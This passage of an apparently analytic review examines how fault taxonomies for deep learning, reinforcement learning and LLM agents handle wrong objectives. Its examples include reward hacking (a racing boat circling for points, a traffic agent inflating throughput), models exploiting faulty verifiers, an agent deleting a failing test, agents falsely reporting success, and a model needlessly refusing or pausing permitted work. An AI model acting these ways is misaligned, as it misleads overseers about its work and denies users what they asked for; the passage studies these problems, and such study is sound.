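Two more such posts among the mined artefacts would have cut it to less than two and a half. One interviewee can supply several tags, so the reports are not independent, and the 11 tags may come from fewer than 11 people. If the reports were independent, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 3% of the time. The interviewers also asked everyone about loss functions, and a direct question prompts people to remember things they would never have posted about.

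The contrast is still evidence about the sources. Someone who read only the mined artefacts would have found a single wrongly selected loss and might have concluded that the problem hardly exists. We can't infer from the counts how common the problem is in practice, because a tag records only that somebody mentioned it, and neither source is a random sample of faults.

Of the survey respondents, 65% had encountered loss function faults, which from the percentages must be 13 of the 20 who answered that question. Seven of the 13 called these faults major and four called them critical, a combined 85%. Only the training data category had a higher combined share, at 94%. Ten of the 13 reported medium or high effort to find and fix loss function faults. The survey is only a rough check because its questions covered the Loss Function category as a whole, so the answers combine poorly chosen loss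 functions with errors in calculating the loss.

Respondents could also describe faults they thought were missing from the taxonomy. Humbatova and colleagues placed three of the suggestions in the taxonomy and judged three others to be general coding problems. They left out the last because it described a fault's effect, not its cause. That is reasonable for a taxonomy of causes, but a developer who sees a model do the wrong thing and doesn't know why can only report the effect.

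### A wrong goal, or a poor means to the right one?

"Wrong selection of loss function" can describe two different situations. The developers may have trained the model for something they did not want, or they may have known what they wanted and measured it properly but picked a loss that was bad at achieving it.

Poorly suited losses are a common technical problem. In *Addressing the Loss-Metric Mismatch with Adaptive Loss Alignment*, Huang, Zhai and colleagues (2019) note that the loss is often only a substitute for the metric developers care about, and that lowering it does not always improve the metric. They use a second learning system to keep adjusting the loss during training. This system receives a reward of +1 when the metric improves on data held back from training, and −1 when it gets worse.

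This remedy only makes sense if the metric is right. *AnyLoss* (2024), which turns a family of classification metrics into usable loss functions, makes the same assumption by treating a better score on the chosen metric as the ultimate goal of learning. But metrics can be wrong too. *Beyond Surrogates* (Pu, Lian and Chen, 2026) describes a frequent problem in industry, where a system improves on the developers' offline tests but does no better in actual use.

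We can therefore use the metric to distinguish the two situations. For example, suppose a model has to find rare positive cases in data with 95 negatives and 5 positives. One model labels every case negative. Another finds four of the five positives but also raises ten false alarms.

| | Always "negative" | Finds 4 of 5 positives |
|---|---|---|
| Negatives correct | 95 of 95 | 85 of 95 |
| Positives correct | 0 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
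| Accuracy | 95% | 89% |
| Average of the two classes' rates | 50% | 85% |
| Mistakes, all counted equally | 5 | 11 |
| Mistakes, with each missed positive counted 19 times | 95 | 29 |

Accuracy favours the model that never finds anything. So does a loss that counts all mistakes equally. (Training would use a smoother score than a count of mistakes, but the imbalance works in much the same way.) Weighting each positive by 95/5 = 19 gives the two classes equal influence, and the ranking reverses:

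L = 19 × (missed positives) + (false alarms)

Suppose two teams both trained with equal weights and got the useless model. One team judges its models by the average of the two classes' rates. It sees 50%, realizes that something is wrong and adds the weights, and the average rises. This team had the right goal and a metric that measured it, but its original loss was a poor means of reaching that goal.

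The other team's problem is objective misspecification. It judges its models by accuracy and is satisfied with 95%. The loss and the metric are consistent with each other but both wrong, so the team can't find the problem from its figures. Somebody has to notice that the model has never found a positive case and object that nobody wanted this.

Both teams might make the same repair, adding a weight of 19 to one line of code. A labeller who sees only the commits would reasonably classify both faults as "wrong selection of loss function". With more context, the same labeller might choose "wrong performance metric" for the accuracy team's fault, or "unbalanced training data" for either fault.

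Humbatova and colleagues give one interview quotation for the Loss Function category, and it describes almost exactly this problem. The interviewee needed "a more balanced loss function" than one that predicted a single class very well and failed on the others. This person evidently knew how the model was doing on each class, which suggests that the team's measurements were good enough to expose the fault. But the team may also have trusted an overall score for months before anyone looked at the separate classes.

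Most of the 12 reports of wrong selection are probably about a poor means to the intended goal. Developers can report a bad choice only after they notice it, usually through a metric. Some of the same researchers later interpreted the category this way in *DeepCrime* (Humbatova, Jahangirova and Tonella, 2021). Their tool plants artificial faults, including a changed loss function, and detects them by a drop in accuracy or another fixed measure of quality.

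The boat race and the chatbot resemble the team that trusted accuracy, because their figures looked good too. Both could fit under "wrong selection of loss function" if a reward function counts as a loss, though no type in the taxonomy mentions rewards. They could also fit under "wrong performance metric", which is closer to the central problem. Only two of the 375 reports are of that type, and the taxonomy describes it briefly as a bad choice of metric for testing a trained model.

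A wrong objective could also be classified under wrong labels, since the loss depends on the labels, but that type seems to be meant for labels that are simply incorrect, such as a picture of a dog marked "cat". Humbatova and colleagues discuss it alongside the manual work of labelling and cleaning data, and their interviewees found such errors common and annoying. In the summarising experiment by Ziegler and colleagues, the labels that favoured copying mostly recorded real preferences, so cleaning the data would not have helped.

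The missed coin (D) would go under Training Data Quality, but the nearest types there, "unbalanced training data" and "low quality training data", are not close fits. In the taxonomy, "unbalanced" refers to data in which some classes have too few examples, and "low quality" refers to problems such as missing pieces, unrelated images and the lack of a standard format. CoinRun's training levels had none of these defects. A developer who checked the training data would still be looking in the right place, since the fix was to change some of those levels. But the developer could not tell from the label that the model had learned to play the game well while pursuing something other than the coin.

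## Two taxonomies of reinforcement learning faults and the place of the reward function

The 2020 taxonomy covers loss functions but has no fault type that mentions rewards. Two later teams used similar methods to classify faults in deep reinforcement learning, where the reward function is the objective. They disagree about whether a badly designed reward is a fault. *Faults in Deep Reinforcement Learning Programs* (Nikanjam, Morovati and colleagues, 2021) lists 11 types of fault, none about reward design. *muPRL* (Thomas and colleagues, 2024) lists a poor reward function as a fault, and it is the most common one in their material.

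### 27 faults from 761 artefacts

Nikanjam and colleagues at Polytechnique Montréal collected questions about reinforcement learning from Stack Overflow and issues from the GitHub repositories of four frameworks: OpenAI Gym, Dopamine, Keras-rl and Tensorforce. They wanted only solved problems, so they kept the 329 questions (of 2,072) with an accepted answer and the 432 issues (of 761) that developers had closed. This left 761 artefacts in total, coincidentally the same as the initial number of issues.

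They then excluded the same kinds of artefact as the 2020 study did, such as framework bugs and ordinary programming errors. They reported 47 problems, about 86% of them from Stack Overflow, and ended up with 27 labelled faults.

| Category | Types of fault |
|---|---|
| Interacting with the environment | Not advancing the environment to its next state; missing its end state; not resetting or closing it |
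| Exploring the environment | No exploration; a poor rate of exploration |
| Updating networks | Wrong update rule; poor update frequency; updating the wrong network or parameters; wrong gradients |
| Output layer | Wrong output; wrong activation function |

Exploration means trying actions other than the one that currently looks best. In all of these types, the reward is just a number that the program collects from the environment after each action. Developers also use it to notice that something is wrong. In the main example, a programmer training an agent to balance a pole on a moving cart found that it got stuck at a low reward. The agent never explored, because it always took the action its network rated highest.

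The restriction to solved problems probably also removed questions about reward design. The team looked at 207 of the questions without an accepted answer and put 27% of them in a group that included attempts to apply reinforcement learning to a particular problem, such as making a vehicle seek a target. They explain that such questions have no absolute answer, and the question of what to reward is of this kind.

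They merged their 11 types with the 2020 taxonomy, which restored the loss function faults. But they removed the training data categories, reasoning that a reinforcement learning agent gathers its own data by interacting with the environment. That leaves no obvious place for the missed coin (D), where the fault was in the training levels.

### Three comments about problem formulation

To check the taxonomy, Nikanjam and colleagues emailed 210 people with reinforcement learning experience, and 19 of them (8 researchers and 11 developers) completed a survey. At least 37% of respondents had encountered each type of fault. Missing exploration was among the most familiar faults, at 89%, and 63% called it both major and hard to fix.

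The survey ended by asking participants whether they had seen problems it did not cover. Two named general coding problems, two described the effects of a fault rather than its cause, and one named a fault that can occur in any deep learning program. Three commented on how the problem is defined and formulated, including evaluation metrics and the reward function. Nikanjam and colleagues judged these three comments "not directly related to faults in DRL [deep reinforcement learning] programs". They give the example "Problems related to defining reward systems for new environments for efficient learning."

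They don't argue the point further, but it is consistent with their stated scope of faults that developers meet when implementing a reinforcement learning algorithm. The algorithm takes the reward as given and searches for behaviour that raises it, so it can be free of faults even when the reward is wrong.

However, a program contains more than its algorithm, and when developers build their own environment, the reward function is part of the code they write. By the standard of Avižienis and colleagues, a bad reward would be a fault in the specification. Three people in 19 is also a fair number for a subject that none of the 11 survey questions covered. But the one published comment is about efficient learning, and it could easily have come from someone whose agent was learning too slowly and who did not suspect that it was learning the wrong thing.

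Two years later the same laboratory did classify problems with rewards, but as "challenges". Morovati, Tambon and colleagues (2023), in *Common Challenges of Deep Reinforcement Learning Applications Development*, sorted 870 relevant Stack Overflow posts into a taxonomy of 21 challenges. One category covers implementing a reward. For example, a programmer building an agent for the game Flappy Bird could not work out how to turn the screen image into points. Conceptual questions, such as how to formulate the reward signal for a particular problem, share a separate category with questions about states and actions. Anything somebody found difficult can count as a challenge, so the team did not have to decide whether a poorly conceived reward is a mistake.

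### The reward branch in muPRL

Thomas and colleagues started from 2,787 artefacts: 1,120 issues, pull requests and commits from GitHub, and 1,667 posts from Stack Overflow and two sister sites on artificial intelligence and data science. Two people labelled each post, using software preloaded with the labels of Nikanjam and colleagues. Their agreement score was 0.546 before they met to discuss conflicts and 0.926 afterwards, on a scale where 1 is perfect and data below 0.667 are generally considered unreliable. The increase mostly shows that the meetings resolved their conflicts.

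The result has eight top-level categories, one of which is Reward Function. The text gives 48 types of fault, although the published diagram shows 45, with 112 instances between them. These are the types in the reward branch:

| Type of fault | Meaning | Forum posts | GitHub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suboptimal reward function | The reward is poorly designed, for example because its parts have bad weights | 7 | 8 |
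| Sparse reward | The agent receives points only rarely, such as at the end of an episode | 1 | 0 |
| Reward not defined for the entire range of behaviour | The reward does not account for everything the agent might do | 0 | 1 |
| Potential of terminal step not fixed to zero | A mistake in adding extra points to guide learning | 0 | 2 |
| Missing reward normalisation or scaling | The rewards are too large or too small for training to work well | 4 | 3 |
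| Unnecessary reward normalisation | Rescaling the rewards makes training worse | 0 | 1 |
| Wrapping the reward after observation normalisation | The program applies two processing steps in a poor order | 0 | 1 |
| Suboptimal discount factor | The agent cares too much or too little about later rewards | 6 | 1 |

An episode is one run from a starting state to an end state. The reward branch has 35 of the 112 instances, more than any other branch. Within it, the type "suboptimal reward function" has 15, and no other type in the taxonomy has more than seven.

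The first four types concern the definition of the reward and account for 19 instances, or 17% of the total. If such faults had been equally common in the material of Nikanjam and colleagues, the chance of finding none among 27 would have been less than 1%. So the difference between the two taxonomies probably comes from where the researchers looked or what they accepted as a fault, rather than from chance.

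A large part of the answer seems to be whose faults they studied. Thomas and colleagues kept six of the 11 earlier types and dropped the other five. One reason for dropping a type was that it could affect only people who write their own version of a reinforcement learning algorithm. They were interested in people who apply a ready-made algorithm to an engineering problem. The framework calculates the gradients for these people, so they can't get that step wrong, but they still have to describe the task, choose the settings and decide what earns a reward.

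Many users of OpenAI Gym, by contrast, do not design a reward, because Gym supplies standard environments for developing algorithms, such as the pole and cart, and each comes with its own reward. A study of their programs will therefore contain few faults in reward design, however the researchers define a fault. The survey comment quoted above was specifically about "new environments".

The other reasons for dropping earlier types depended heavily on judgement. Thomas and colleagues found that some of the associated posts were how-to questions and others described general coding errors, which the earlier team had also tried to exclude. They also left out posts with "how" in the title, as the 2018 and 2020 studies had.

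The boat race (B) fits this taxonomy easily as a suboptimal reward function, or a reward that failed to account for everything the agent might do. The flattering chatbot (C) would go under the same type because its reward signals were poorly balanced. The reversed sign (A) would probably be excluded as a general coding error. For the missed coin (D), the nearest type is "non-random starting state", which has three instances and sits under Training Process. It describes an agent that starts from the same state every time and so overfits, learning habits that work only there. That is fairly close to a coin that is always in the same place, though the label would not show that the agent had learned a different goal.

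### A shaping reward that changes the goal

The fault with the terminal potential concerns shaping rewards, the extra points that make a task easier to learn. It is the most technical of the four faults, but the only one whose effect on the goal can be calculated exactly.

To use the standard method, a developer gives each state s a potential Φ(s), a rough guess at how promising the state is. Whenever the agent moves from s to a new state s′, the program adds

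F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to its reward. Here γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. In an episode of two steps, from s₀ through s₁ to s₂, the extra points add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] = γ²Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₀)

The potential of the middle state cancels out, because the second step takes back what the first one added. The same happens in an episode of any length T, which leaves

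γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The agent can't change Φ(s₀), because that depends only on where it starts. But it can affect its final state, as *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) points out, and therefore the other term. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) explains that each move subtracts the potential that the previous move added. Since no move follows the last one, the potential of the final state stays in the total unless it is zero.

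A delivery robot, for example, might start at the 4-metre mark of a corridor with doors at the 2-metre and 8-metre marks. Its parcel is for the nearer door, and delivering it there earns 10 points. Leaving it at the far door earns 5, because a neighbour will eventually pass it on. Either delivery ends the episode. Most parcels go to the far end of the corridor, so the developer encourages the robot to move that way by using its position in metres as the potential. For simplicity, γ = 1.

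| | Near door (right) | Far door (wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for the delivery | 10 | 5 |
| Potential at the door | 2 | 8 |
| Extra points on the way | 2 − 4 = −2 | 8 − 4 = +4 |
| Total | 8 | 9 |
| Extra points if both doors have potential 0 | 0 − 4 = −4 | 0 − 4 = −4 |
| Corrected total | 6 | 1 |

The robot earns more by going to the wrong door, so a good training algorithm will train it to go there. The program runs without an error and computes every reward exactly as written. Setting the potential to zero at both doors restores the original gap of five points, because the extra points then total −4 whichever door the robot reaches.

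The fault does not always change the robot's choice. Here the robot chooses the far door because that door's advantage in potential (6) is greater than its disadvantage in real points (5). If the wrong delivery had earned 3 points instead of 5, the totals would have been 8 for the right door and 7 for the far door, and the robot would have gone to the right door despite the fault.

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that shaping of this form leaves the best behaviour unchanged, and developers who use it rely on that guarantee. The guarantee holds if episodes never end or if they end in states with zero potential. It also rules out loops like the boat's in CoastRunners. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that an agent can still earn positive shaping points on individual moves around a loop. It gains nothing overall,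 because the discounted sum of shaping points is the same for every way of behaving.

A non-zero terminal potential can also be deliberate. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) describes tasks in which the agent earns nothing until it reaches a goal. If the shaping rewards cancel out exactly, all episodes that fall short of the goal have the same return, which doesn't show the agent how close it came. The paper's method therefore keeps non-zero potentials at the end of an episode. A labeller who sees such a potential in code needs to know whether the developer was relying on the guarantee.

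If the robot's developer was, the fault is closer to an objective implementation error than to misspecification. The developer had a suitable objective, the delivery reward, and believed that the extra points would not change the best behaviour. The robot scores well on the formula in the code, but its deliveries earn only 5 of a possible 10 points on the original reward. The developer can discover this with the same check used for implementation errors, plotting the original reward separately, which was not possible for the boat because it had no second, correct reward.

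### Slow learning or a wrong goal

A reward can be bad because the agent learns slowly from it, or because the behaviour that earns the most reward is not the behaviour the developer wants. More training may help in the first case, but in the second it makes the agent better at behaviour the developer does not want. Thomas and colleagues do not separate these two problems. Their descriptions mostly concern how well training works, but several of their fault types can include both problems.

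A sparse reward usually slows learning. Giving a point only for finishing a race matches what the boat's designers wanted, but an agent that starts by steering at random may never finish and so never receive the point. The usual remedy is to add points along the way, but a developer who does this carelessly could introduce a wrong goal, so that the boat learns to circle a lagoon collecting points instead of finishing the race.

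The fault "suboptimal reward function" is harder to place. Thomas and colleagues illustrate it with a four-legged robot whose reward encourages speed and penalises vibration and energy use. Developers have to set the weight of each part by hand. In a simpler version, the reward is speed minus w times energy, and walking at a speed of 1 uses 2 units of energy. With w = 0.2, walking earns 0.6 and standing still earns 0, so the robot learns to walk. With w = 0.6, walking earns −0.2, so the robot does best by standing still. A smaller error in the weight might only have made it learn an awkward gait or learn more slowly.

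A reward that is not defined for the full range of behaviour is more likely to produce a wrong goal. For example, a robot in a maze might lose a point every second until it finds the exit, while the program returns zero for any position outside the map. A robot that slips out through a gap in the wall then stops losing points without having solved the maze. The designer had not thought of this possibility, and roughly the same thing happened with the boat. However, this type of fault has only one recorded instance.

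Even the fault types that look purely technical can change the goal. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number does not change the best behaviour, but clipping, a common alternative that cuts off values above a limit, may do so. With a limit of 1, the agent has no reason to prefer a treasure worth 10 to one worth 1. The discount factor, γ, can also change which behaviour is best. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives on the thirtieth step is worth 10 × 0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.47 at the start, less than a reward of 1 on the first step. With γ = 0.99, it is worth about 7.5.

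The same distinction appears in research on language models. Developers often train these models with a verifier, a program that rewards an answer if it matches a reference or passes a set of tests, and verifiers make mistakes. Suppose a verifier randomly accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones. Correct answers still earn more on average, so the mistakes need not change what the model should learn. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) cites a theoretical analysis of such random errors, in which perfect learning remains possible if the verifier accepts correct answers at a higher rate than wrong ones, as in this example, and training collapses if it accepts them at a lower rate.

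Systematic mistakes are different, because a model can learn to trigger them. In the same paper's controlled experiments with faulty verifiers, training was delayed, plateaued below the best achievable level or sometimes collapsed. The verifier's initial error rate did not fully explain which of these occurred. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), which compares results across many studies, concludes that the outcome depends more on whether the model can exploit an error than on how often the error occurs. The number of faults in a reward function is therefore a poor guide to how much harm they do.

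The published counts don't show how many of the 15 suboptimal rewards gave the agent a wrong goal. Most were probably a poor means to the right goal, as with the badly chosen loss functions in the 2020 study. Still, wrong goals are easier to find with a category that includes some of them than with no category.

### What the testing tools can insert and detect

Thomas and colleagues built their taxonomy to derive mutation operators, which are rules for inserting artificial faults into a program to check whether its tests detect them. Three of the 15 operators they proposed concern the reward: one changes the discount factor, one makes the reward sparse and one changes its scale. None changes which behaviour earns points, although a large enough change to the discount factor can alter which behaviour is best, as in the treasure example.

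The most common fault in the taxonomy therefore has no operator of its own. This is understandable, because an operator has to work on any program, and nobody can write a rule that rewards the wrong behaviour without knowing what the right behaviour is. But a team could use all 15 operators, find that its tests catch every inserted fault, and still have no evidence that the tests would catch a badly designed reward.

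Researchers can insert such faults by writing them separately for each environment. *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (2026) does this to test whether explanations of an agent's behaviour help people repair the agent. The study draws on the taxonomy of Nikanjam and colleagues and an earlier set of mutation operators, and adds faults such as reward hacking. In a treasure-hunting game, the researchers cut the reward for the large treasure from 10 to 1.5, so the agent does better by staying near the small ones. They call this reward imbalance, "a pure value-tuning bug", and distinguish it from reward hacking, which in their terms adds a perverse incentive. In one reward hacking case, an agent controlling traffic lights keeps switching the signals, which inflates the number of cars passing per second while the queues get longer.

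Debugging tools based on the 2021 taxonomy have a similar limitation. Nikanjam and colleagues built one, DRLinter, which checks a program's structure against rules derived from their fault types. On six real faulty programs, it found 75% of the faults and raised no false alarms. It analyzes the code without running it, so at best it could detect that the program collects a reward, not whether the reward is sensible.

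In *Toward Debugging Deep Reinforcement Learning Programs with RLExplorer*, Bouchoucha, Haj Yahmed and colleagues (2024) present a later tool that monitors the training itself. They tested it on 11 faulty programs from Stack Overflow and report that it diagnosed the fault in 83% of cases. In a trial with 15 developers, those using the tool found 3.6 times as many faults as those debugging by hand.

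RLExplorer checks that the agent's total reward varies less as training goes on, and if it doesn't, the tool gives a poor rate of exploration as the likely cause. The boat would presumably have passed this check once it had settled into its routine. But the tool also warns when an agent keeps returning to the same states within an episode, and this check might well have flagged the boat's circling in the lagoon. The warning would have pointed to the wrong cause, because Bouchoucha and colleagues attribute such repetition to an agent that is stuck and needs to explore further, whereas the boat circled because doing so earned a high reward. A developer who followed the advice could have spent days adjusting the exploration rate before looking at the reward.

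### Studies from 2025 and 2026

Most of the more recent studies keep a category for reward faults, but what it covers varies considerably. Gou and Lu (2026), in *Detecting Silent Faults at the Environment–Trainer Boundary in Reinforcement Learning*, include rewards among the values that can go wrong between a simulated environment and the training program. They deliberately corrupted observations, actions, rewards and other data on four simulated tasks, and found that learning curves did not reveal most of these faults.

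The researchers replaced all the rewards with zeros on Pendulum, a task in which the best possible total is 0 and every mistake loses points. The training log then showed a perfect score, while the agents' real scores were between −1,196 and −1,639. Comparing a reward record kept at the environment with one kept by the training program exposed every such fault in the 585 runs where they tried it. But they acknowledge that the comparison can't detect faults inside the environment. The boat's points reached the training program exactly as the game had awarded them, so the two records would have matched.

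The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes finer distinctions than either taxonomy. Its chapter on common failures has separate headings for reward hacking, mismatch between reward and metric, and sparse rewards, and it groups sparse rewards with exploration problems. This roughly separates wrong goals from slow learning, but the chapter is a guide to diagnosis and does not count faults from bug reports.

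Most of the new lists come from people who train language models. *What Broke & Why* (2026) is a practical guide based on four training programmes, and its "reward-driven" failures are length bias and repetition. *LEGO-RL* (2026) describes problems its developers met while training coding agents, and divides them into cases where the agent exploits the way it earns its reward and cases where the reward no longer reflects what the agent did. These teams were watching their own models closely and had a strong interest in whether the rewards were meaningful.

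Wrong goals remain hard to find in public bug reports. *From RL Papers to Framework Code* (2026) screened 7,075 issues and discussions from seven frameworks for training language models, using keywords for 13 known kinds of failure. Only 48 threads reported a failure that the person had seen in a training run. Of these, 23 described a collapse or divergence, such as a reward that dropped to zero, without naming a cause, and 12 attributed the failure to a mismatch between the probabilities the model used when generating text and those used in training. Developers would have neither of these reasons to open an issue about a model that has learned to collect its reward in the wrong way.

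## Fault taxonomies of language-model agents

The programmers in the earlier studies mostly trained their own models. Many programmers now take a finished language model from a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic and write a program around it that uses the model's output to carry out actions. The resulting agent has four main parts. The model takes text as input and produces text as output. The control loop, which is ordinary code, sends the model its instructions and the task, carries out the action specified in the output, adds the result to the text and sends it all back. The loop repeats these steps until the output indicates that the task is finished or the loop reaches a limit. The tools are the available actions, such as searching the web or editing a file. The memory stores what the agent will need later and what no longer fits in the model's input.

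Suppose a user asks an agent to repair a program that fails a test. The model outputs a request for the program's file in a fixed format that the loop can read. The loop opens the file and returns its contents, the model generates a change, and the loop makes the change and runs the test again. The loop may misread the request, open the wrong file or never stop, which are all familiar bugs. Even if the loop works perfectly, the model may delete the test, which removes the failure without repairing the program. The people who wrote the loop did not choose the model's training objective and usually can't change it.

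### 385 faults from 40 repositories

Mehil Shah, Morovati and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*, studied bug reports about agent software on GitHub. Mehil Shah is a different person from the Shah of *Goal Misgeneralization*. Morovati had also worked on the reinforcement learning studies from Polytechnique Montréal. They chose 40 Python repositories, each with at least 30 issues and more than 1,000 stars, which users award as a kind of bookmark.

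The team wanted faults that somebody had diagnosed and repaired, so they collected closed issues and merged pull requests (changes that the maintainers had accepted). Keyword filters produced 24,193 of these. The team removed items about examples and tests, among others, then used the language model GPT-4.1 to discard items that were not bugs, including feature requests, user mistakes and reports that nobody could reproduce. This left 13,602 items, from which they drew a random sample of 385, with each kind of repository represented proportionally. As a result, 234 came from frameworks for building agents and only 37 from finished applications.

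They sorted the sample into 34 types of fault, in 14 categories and four dimensions:

| Dimension | Categories, with number of faults | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Agent reasoning and control | Interaction with the language model (48); agent lifecycle and state (38) | 86 |
| Context and memory | Input interpretation (59); memory management (8) | 67 |
| Tooling, integration and actuation | Resource interaction (21); external access (19); tool invocation (11); system coordination (6); execution monitoring (5) | 62 |
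| System infrastructure and reliability | Dependencies and environment (72); failure handling (47); platform compatibility (15); user interface (13); documentation (8) | 155 |

The published counts add up to 370, and Shah and colleagues don't account for the other 15.

The faults under "Agent reasoning and control" are mundane errors rather than wrong goals. The 48 faults in interaction with the language model lie in the connection to it. For example, the program requests a model that the provider doesn't support, or miscounts the tokens (the small pieces of text in which providers measure usage). The 38 lifecycle faults concern the order of steps, the handover of tasks and the rule for stopping. One agent built with Microsoft's AutoGen framework kept running because the code that should have ended it was faulty. None of the 14 categories covers an agent that competently pursues something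 its user did not want.

Shah and colleagues recorded symptoms separately from faults, and disobeyed instructions appear among the symptoms. They classed 24 symptoms (6.8%) as "agent behaviour anomalies", such as repeated steps, lost context or an agent that violates its assigned role. In one issue about OpenAI's toolkit for building agents, the agent kept giving answers that broke its role instructions. Half of the 24 anomalies occurred alongside problems in state management, where the program mishandles its own record of what has happened so far. If the program loses the instructions before they reach the model, the agent will seem disobedient even though the model never received them.

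The most common root cause was data schema mismatch (28.0%), in which one part of the system passes on data in a form that another part isn't built to handle. In Haystack, a framework for search and question answering, a function returned nothing instead of a pair of values, and the program crashed. The second most common was dependency drift (21.9%), in which an outside library changed and the agent software was no longer compatible with it. "Configuration ambiguity" (4.2%) refers to settings that two components read differently, not to unclear instructions.

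The profile resembles that of the 2018 study of TensorFlow programs, where framework changes were the most common cause. Data in the wrong form also accounted for a large share of the faults in the 2020 taxonomy. Building a program around a language model seems to have had less effect than one might expect on the kinds of bugs maintainers fix.

### What developers found missing

Shah and colleagues then surveyed 145 practitioners, a little under half of whom had at least a year's experience with agents. The practitioners rated the relevance of the 34 types at 3.97 on average, on a scale from 1 to 5, and 83.8% said the taxonomy broadly covered the faults they had encountered. These responses are good evidence that the listed faults occur in practice, but much weaker evidence that none are missing, because participants rated a finished list.

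In the open comments, one respondent wanted the taxonomy to separate syntactic failures, which break a format, from semantic failures, where "the LLM output looks correct but is logically wrong". Shah and colleagues agree that the distinction may need clearer treatment, and give the example of an agent that reports success even though its program failed to compile. Nikanjam and colleagues were less receptive to the three comments about reward design in their survey.

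Semantic failures include much more than wrong goals. An agent that reports success after a failed compilation may have misread the error message, or its training may have rewarded confident reports of success. Either way, the developer sees the same false report and could correctly label it a "semantic failure".

Other respondents said the taxonomy lacked a category for coordination between agents. In explaining this gap, Shah and colleagues note that a correctly formed message can still change another agent's goal. This is the closest the study comes to discussing unintended goals. One respondent described agents that keep running after they have solved the task and call outside services until they hit a limit. The cause could be a bad stopping rule in the loop or a tendency of the model, and each would need a different fix.

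### Records of agents at work

Bug reports include only the faults that somebody decided to report. Other researchers give agents tasks and read the traces, the step-by-step records of what the agents did.

Lu, Li and Huo (2025), in *Exploring Autonomous Agents*, ran 34 tasks in web crawling, data analysis and file handling on three agent frameworks, each with two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. Of the 204 runs, 104 failed. Three of the researchers read the logs and identified 19 causes of failure across three phases. In planning, the agent breaks the task down badly, repeats a failed step or plans something its other parts can't do. In execution, it doesn't use the available tools, writes faulty code or lacks a file or package it needs. In the response phase, it loses part of the conversation, answers in the wrong format or runs out of rounds. Lu, Li and Huo don't report how often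 each cause occurred.

One of the execution causes is code that conflicts with its original goal. It is listed with syntax errors and wrong parameters, so it seems to mean a bad step towards the user's task rather than a step towards a different task.

The smaller model failed in 48 runs, compared with 56 for GPT-4o. According to Lu and colleagues, GPT-4o often produced a valid plan and then stopped, either to ask for confirmation or because its safety training made it refuse to collect data from websites. In one case, the planner asked whether to use a linear analysis when the user had already specified one. These behaviors come from the model, so fixing the loop's code could not correct them. The taxonomy classifies the needless question under planning because it occurred in that phase.

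The researchers counted a run as successful if its output exactly matched the right answer, and they looked for causes only in failed runs. If an agent had found the right answer by a forbidden route, they would have counted the run as a success and not examined how the agent got there.

*DuMateBench* (2026) covers newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, but it also samples only runs that did not complete their task. Unfinished work accounted for 28% of the sample for one agent and 32% for the other, and wrong implementation or tool use accounted for 30% and 22%, respectively. *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* (2025) identifies four recurring patterns in 900 traces. One of them, over-helpfulness, is a little closer to a wrong goal, because the model substitutes a plausible alternative without saying so when something the user asked about doesn't exist.

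### "Specification" and "misalignment" in the taxonomy of Cemri and colleagues

The best-known taxonomy of this kind uses two words that AI safety researchers also use, with different meanings. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, studied systems in which several agents share the work, for example with one writing code and another checking it. An early version rested on more than 200 tasks, while the latest covers 1,642 traces from seven frameworks. Both have 14 failure modes in three categories. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives the shares from the early version:

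| Category | What it covers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Specification issues | Weak system design and unclear instructions to the agents | 41.77% |
| Inter-agent misalignment | Poor coordination between agents | 36.94% |
| Task verification | Missing or faulty checks on the work | 21.30% |

Cemri and colleagues define specification issues as failures that stem from design decisions and from "poor or ambiguous prompt specifications". A prompt is the text that tells an agent what to do, and it is separate from the training objective. The paper's definitions rule out attributing 79% of the failures to badly specified objectives or misaligned AI, which the category names alone might suggest. Cemri and colleagues later renamed specification issues "system design issues", which describes the category better. Its largest mode is an agent repeating steps it has already taken, which accounts for 15.7%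 of failures in the latest version.

"Misalignment" here is among the agents. A diagram in the first version of the paper describes the category as "Agent Coordination", and *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026) paraphrases it as breakdowns in coordination, such as restarting a conversation or ignoring another agent's input. In AI safety, the word usually describes a system whose goals differ from those of the people it is meant to serve. Agents that work together smoothly towards something no person wanted would be misaligned only in this second sense.

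A few modes could still contain a wrong goal. These are the nearest ones, with definitions from *LumiMAS* (2025) and shares from *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026):

| Mode | Category | Definition | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disobeying the task specification | System design | The agent does not keep to the task's constraints or requirements | 11.8% |
| Task derailment | Inter-agent misalignment | The agent deviates from the intended goal | 7.4% |
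| Reasoning–action mismatch | Inter-agent misalignment | What the agent does is inconsistent with its reasoning | about 13% |

The agent that deletes a failing test would probably be labelled as disobedient. So would an agent that overlooked a requirement in a long conversation, since the labels record what an agent did and not why. To identify a misgeneralised goal, a labeller would also have to ask whether the agent could have done the task and whether its behaviour fits some other goal, which none of the 14 modes requires. Cemri and colleagues also set aside failures that stem from the language model itself, because they wanted to learn how to design better systems around it. The two modes that could plausibly reflect wrong goals, disobedience and derailment, make up 19% of the failures, and wrong goals probably account for only a small part of that.

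*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) extends this work to agents that have different owners and keep their information private. It treats "scope distortion", which occurs when one agent delegates a task to another, as a sharper form of disobeying the task specification. Some of the earlier failure modes also change meaning when a labeller judges each agent by what its own user wanted. This is a step towards classifying agents by whose goals they serve, but the taxonomy still deals with failures between agents.

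### Tests that look for cheating

Safety researchers instead decide beforehand what would count as cheating, give an agent the opportunity to cheat, and count how often it does.

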